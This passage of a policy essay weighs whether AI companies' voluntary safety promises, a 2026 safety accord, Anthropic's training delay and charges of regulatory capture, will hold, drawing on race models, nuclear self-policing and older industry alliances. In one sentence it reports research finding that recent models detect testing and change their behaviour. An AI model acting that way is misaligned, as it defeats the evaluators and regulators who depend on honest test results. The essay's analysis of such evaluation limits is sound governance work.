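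The companies also kept launching products. On the day Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI presented new products at its developer conference, including a personal assistant meant to work more independently. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, when it was either preparing to delay the next generation or about to decide to do so. At Google DeepMind, whose chairman had endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay, the new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said Gemini's releases had sped up partly because AI was playing a growing role in its own development. 凤凰网 reported his remarks, published on 29 November, citing the Financial Times.

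OpenAI and Anthropic made different decisions about going public. Altman announced on 12 September that OpenAI would not do so in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay did not prevent it from seeking more money. By the end of the month it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. It had warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Public shareholders may now press it to move faster, and the January training date will be an early test of how it responds.

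### Rival political funds

While the companies' leaders were endorsing one another's safety essays, the industry was funding opposite sides in the midterm elections. Andreessen Horowitz, one of Fairshake's main donors, and Brockman helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future in August 2025, with more than $100 million in commitments. The group favours a single, light set of national rules over separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

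In a New York primary for Congress, Leading the Future advertised against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. A committee linked to Public First Action advertised for him.

Brockman and his wife also gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to official filings cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donations may have had nothing to do with the accord, but they made one of its signatories one of the largest individual donors to the other side's political committee.

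The AI companies signed the same safety accord after backing rival political funds, whereas cryptocurrency firms kept their money in a common fund even while they quarrelled over a bill. The AI companies gave most of their money before the September essay, so it isn't evidence that anyone went back on an endorsement. But the waiting period that Amodei wants would need an act of Congress, and the two funds had been trying to elect candidates who would probably disagree about it.

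## How far the older cases apply to AI companies

FanDuel and DraftKings began campaigning together in 2015 because officials were closing them down. When seven AI companies made their first joint promises in July 2023, they already had customers, and the White House had invited them. They wanted to keep acceptance more than to win it. The threat of strict laws was slight in 2023 and had grown by the autumn of 2026, when, in theory, companies would offer more restraint. The prediction that alliances weaken after a threat has passed is therefore hard to test on them yet, but it can be tested if politicians lose interest.

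AI companies also differ from most earlier alliances in that some, known as open-weight developers, publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run the models.

| Difference | Nearest earlier case | Likely effect on AI promises |
|---|---|---|
| The companies talk of limiting what they develop | DNA suppliers, which refuse a few orders | Keeping the promise costs far more |
| Many foreign and open-weight developers stay outside | DNA suppliers outside the consortium | Outsiders catch up while members wait |
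| Outsiders find progress hard to inspect | Responsible Care before certification | Rivals notice cheating late or never |
| Some leaders say they fear the product | The biologists who paused gene-splicing in 1974 | Leaders may hold back at a loss, but hesitate to punish a cheat |

### Is the safety talk a bid for favourable rules?

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, has made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports his argument that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Sacks expected AI models to queue for approval, as American drivers queue for licences at the DMV, while Chinese developers carried on.

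In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), technology adviser Eric Miller explains how AI rules might shut out rivals. A large company can pay for independent tests and compliance staff, but a ten-person start-up can't. Restrictions on open models would push business customers towards companies that sell access to closed ones. Miller also counts export controls on chips as part of Anthropic's plan, but he argues that the controls have strengthened Chinese chipmakers. If so, they would be a poor way to shut out rivals.

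Some critics who want regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no rules, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply them.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He said many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Kahn adds that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000, though he concedes that big chains probably find it easier to comply. In *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, a writer on the forum LessWrong defends Anthropic's motives, arguing that it gained nothing commercially by antagonising the Trump administration, but accepts that its lobbying also serves its own interests.

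Semafor quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who believes that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried but objects that when a company warns about AI and builds it anyway, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". If he is right, even sincere warnings can help an industry win acceptance.

Yandle's theory suggests looking for the clause that burdens a rival. The exemptions for small start-ups count against the charge of capture, but the evidence on open-weight developers is more troubling. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a powerful model that fails safety tests. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the rule would burden large open-weight developers more. The same difference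 also gives the rule an honest justification, because a dangerous model does more harm if nobody can recall it.

The companies disagreed about this. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models. Three days later Amodei called for mandatory testing, though not for a blanket ban on open models. If his proposal was an attempt at regulatory capture, it was aimed at other large companies, whereas DraftKings and FanDuel lobbied together against newcomers. The published charges also rest on who would gain from the rules, without evidence like the Wyoming emails, in which a lobbyist named the competitors he wanted officials to act against.

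In September, Sacks tested the sincerity of Anthropic and OpenAI by challenging them to slow down without waiting for the government. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he also told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or an approval process. He wrote that they were the frontier, so they could "agree not to build it". He also questioned whether the evaluator METR was independent of Anthropic.

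The challenge has a legal problem, because the Sherman Act would probably forbid such an agreement. Sacks was right, though, that no company needed permission to slow down alone. But a company that sincerely feared losing a race would also refuse to go first, so a refusal doesn't show whether a company is cynical or frightened. Slowing down alone is better evidence of sincerity, because a company that only wanted favourable rules would have little reason to do it. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is only modest evidence, because a short delay also makes a company's lobbying more believable.

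Sacks wanted to discipline the companies through product liability instead, which is the duty to pay for harm that a defective product causes. Europe is extending strict liability, which applies even to careful makers, to standalone software from 9 December 2026. Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but badly for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company's loss stops at bankruptcy. Sacks considers that danger overblown and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear was "becoming a panic". Much of the quarrel over capture is about the size of the danger. If the danger is small, self-interest is the simplest explanation for the companies' requests, but if it is large, the rules they request could protect both the public and Anthropic's profits.

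### What models of a race predict

The companies' own employees usually give a different reason for not slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. Roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so investors have a lot at stake, and American companies fear that China would take the lead if they slowed down.

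Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of a race to build AI in 2013. Each team chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. This number is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins, but care also slows the team down by the same amount. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose there are two teams, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and each team values a safe win by its rival at 0.5. If the leader chooses a care level of 0.6, the follower can overtake it by choosing just under 0.4, which gives it nearly a 0.4 chance of a safe win. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the follower races. If the leader drops to 0.4, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win, and letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Racing no longer pays. The leader can therefore be only as careful as this formula allows,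 up to a maximum of 1:

care = lead ÷ (value of winning safely − value of a rival's safe win)

With a lead of 0.2, care is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises care to 0.8. Keeping the lead at 0.2 but valuing a rival's safe win at 0.8 raises care to 1.

Both teams in this model dread a disaster but take a large risk anyway. Leaders' stated fear of their own product is therefore less reassuring than it seems. How much they would mind somebody else building it safely first matters more, and Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

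The three researchers also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is behind has to take more risks. But in the repeated game, rivals cooperate more easily when they can see what the others are doing. The two results are compatible if they concern different kinds of information. Evidence that a rival is keeping a limit should help, while scores showing exactly who is ahead could do harm if the companies publish them before agreeing on any limit.

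*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a later model by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a patent race. In this model too, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Spending on safety can even increase the risk in the model, because companies that feel safer release less mature systems sooner.

These models suggest that a company can be about as cautious as its lead allows, not that restraint must collapse. Anthropic's delay fits this, since it was shorter than the usual gap between American frontier companies. The older industries offer little to compare with it, because no chemical company expected to win the whole market permanently by releasing more waste for a few months.

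The lead that counts is also the lead over the nearest developer outside any agreement. If five American companies waited together, each would keep its place among the five, but all of them would lose ground to outsiders. The DNA suppliers faced a milder version of this problem. Suppliers outside the consortium saved the cost of screening, but they didn't get closer to a decisive prize whenever a member turned down an order.

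### Can AI companies police one another as nuclear operators do?

A more hopeful argument rests on the small number of AI companies and the danger they share. Amodei drew on it when he asked every frontier company to treat the Hugging Face break-in as its own. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, four from aviation and four from nuclear power, and concludes that voluntary programmes can do an important job. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a handful of developers is easier for the law to keep track of, and their practices are likely to become a benchmark for everyone else.

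The nuclear institute's inspections are demanding. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calling them "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". They also save the operators money. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, and MIT researchers estimated in 1998 that the institute's work had reduced unexpected shutdowns. An AI company can gain in the same way from a rival's warning about a security flaw, but it gains nothing comparable from waiting to train a model.

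The institute is now finding it harder to recruit companies that resemble AI developers. Of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, many of them start-ups, only one had joined the institute's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one start-up said it was "too early" to commit. Some of these companies have designs only on paper and may join later, and the institute was already talking to a dozen others. But its record comes from established utilities that mostly didn't compete with one another, whereas AI developers compete directly, as the reactor start-ups do.

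The institute's supporters have never expected it to work alone. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), a presidential commission considered proposing a similar body for offshore drilling after BP's oil spill that year, and the commission's co-chairman said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation. No regulator in the United States can close down an AI company the way the nuclear commission can close a reactor.

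AI models are also harder to inspect than power plants. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which compares AI testing with clinical trials and aviation, notes that AI's abilities change so quickly that a check before release can soon be out of date. Experts also disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Rost (2026) adds in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models, unlike power plants, can detect that someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so even complete access to a model doesn't guarantee a reliable result.

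Outside certifiers could close part of this gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing how companies run AI models for customers and rates self-regulation the weakest. Only self-regulation blocks any of the measures considered, because those measures need someone trustworthy to certify a company's claims. This rating is only for self-regulation without independent certifiers, so accredited laboratories or auditors could raise it. Six companies must hire auditors by 31 December, but it is not yet clear how independent those auditors will be.

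### Arms treaties and Asilomar

Writers on AI often compare it to nuclear weapons as well as nuclear power. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Several of them discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. By one account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

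This history is a useful warning for the AI companies. A limit on the pace of development that keeps today's leaders ahead gives every developer behind them a reason to refuse, and those are the developers whose agreement would matter most. It is a much weaker model for the companies' own promises. Governments sign treaties and can threaten those that break them, whereas companies that jointly punish a rival risk an antitrust case. Governments also agreed far more about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima than they do now about the danger of AI.

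Inspection is also easier for nuclear treaties than it would be for AI treaties, because nuclear material is physical and AI is mostly software. One researcher in Hatz's review thinks inspectors could manage this problem by focusing on the specialised chips that training requires. But chips give off no radiation to detect, and model weights can be stolen or published, which has no nuclear equivalent. Counting chips would also miss progress that comes from better methods on the same hardware.

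A study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety found that sharing complex safety technology requires a lot of trust, because each side may reveal its secrets. Anthropic faced the same difficulty when it removed evidence from METR's assessment.

AI researchers have themselves drawn the comparison with the Asilomar conference of 1975. In January 2017 a group of them met at the same Californian conference centre and adopted 23 principles, including one against cutting corners on safety in a race. But the biologists of the 1970s had no product to sell, depended on a funder that could enforce limits on their research, and soon came to think they had exaggerated the danger. AI companies are considering limits on their main product, they depend on investors' money, and several of them say the danger is growing.

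### Promises as first drafts of law

Companies may not need to keep a voluntary promise for long if legislators copy it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes many industries that accepted strict outside checks only after disasters. The United States required approval of new drugs after the medicine sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and it tightened the rules after thalidomide. Aviation was different at first. Its leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aircraft couldn't reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards.

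AI companies have already followed this pattern some way. They promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and within two years several states had passed laws on the subject. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei presents this as a deliberate sequence. Anthropic first supported disclosure laws because it wasn't yet clear what form the risks would take. He now wants mandatory testing modelled on aviation regulation, carried out by a government agency or government-authorised private bodies. He adds that the most powerful systems may one day be more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

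So far, however, the state laws have copied the companies' easy promise to publish frameworks but not the harder one to withhold a model whose risks are too high. A company that already publishes a framework loses little when the law requires one, while competitors that don't have to start. DNA suppliers that already screen orders support mandatory screening for similar reasons.

A law can also stop others from setting stricter rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a frontier developer's blueprint that would turn the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and bar states from making their own. Companies would still have to meet the minimum that states had already imposed, but no state could require more. Restraint and campaigning are hardest to separate in a proposal like this. RAND, which studied American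 security rules as precedents for AI, warns that competition casts doubt on self-regulation but that very strict requirements could keep small firms out.

The main weakness of using companies' promises as a draft for law is that legislation is slow, and the promises have to hold until a law passes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the United States and other countries built up their regulation of nuclear power over about seventy years, and Amodei complains that Congress takes years to act while AI changes within months.

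### Can so few cases support a forecast?

Any comparison between AI and older industries can be criticized for its choice of cases. Writers on AI remember the nuclear institute because it seems to have worked, and researchers know most about industries that survived. Historians also can't rerun events without the joint safety promise to see what would have happened. Some of the scholars in Hatz's review make the same complaint about studying the nuclear age, since it happened only once.

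Rost ran into this problem in a study of six ways of governing AI, from software that advises judges on sentencing to the AI companies' voluntary commitments. The voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design and also covered some of the most capable systems, so Rost couldn't tell whether governance was failing because AI had become so capable or because the companies had designed weak commitments. He concludes that six cases support "pattern identification, not causal inference".

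The objection is right that this record can't give a percentage chance that an AI promise will last until 2030. The two older programmes of restraint with the strongest penalties, the New York Clearing House and the nuclear institute, both seem to have changed their members' conduct. But if programmes succeeded half the time whatever their design, both would succeed by luck one time in four. The studies of Responsible Care cover thousands of factories, so they are much better evidence, but only about that one programme.

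A few cases can still disprove a general claim. DNA suppliers have screened orders since 2009 without any law requiring it, so competitors do sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily. Responsible Care's members signed detailed codes but didn't cut pollution faster than other companies, so a public promise isn't always enough to change what companies do.

The older cases can also help rank AI companies' promises by how likely they are to last. They show how particular incentives work, and researchers can check for those incentives in AI companies by finding out how much a company gives up to keep a promise, who can detect a breach, what the company would lose if caught, and how close its rivals are. A promise that requires little sacrifice and is easy to check should outlast one that requires a large sacrifice and is hard for outsiders to check, even if nobody can say how long either will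 last. This ranking could be wrong. If several companies kept a promise that required a large sacrifice for years during a close race, with no outsider able to check and no law requiring it, conviction or some other force would matter more in this industry than the older cases suggest.
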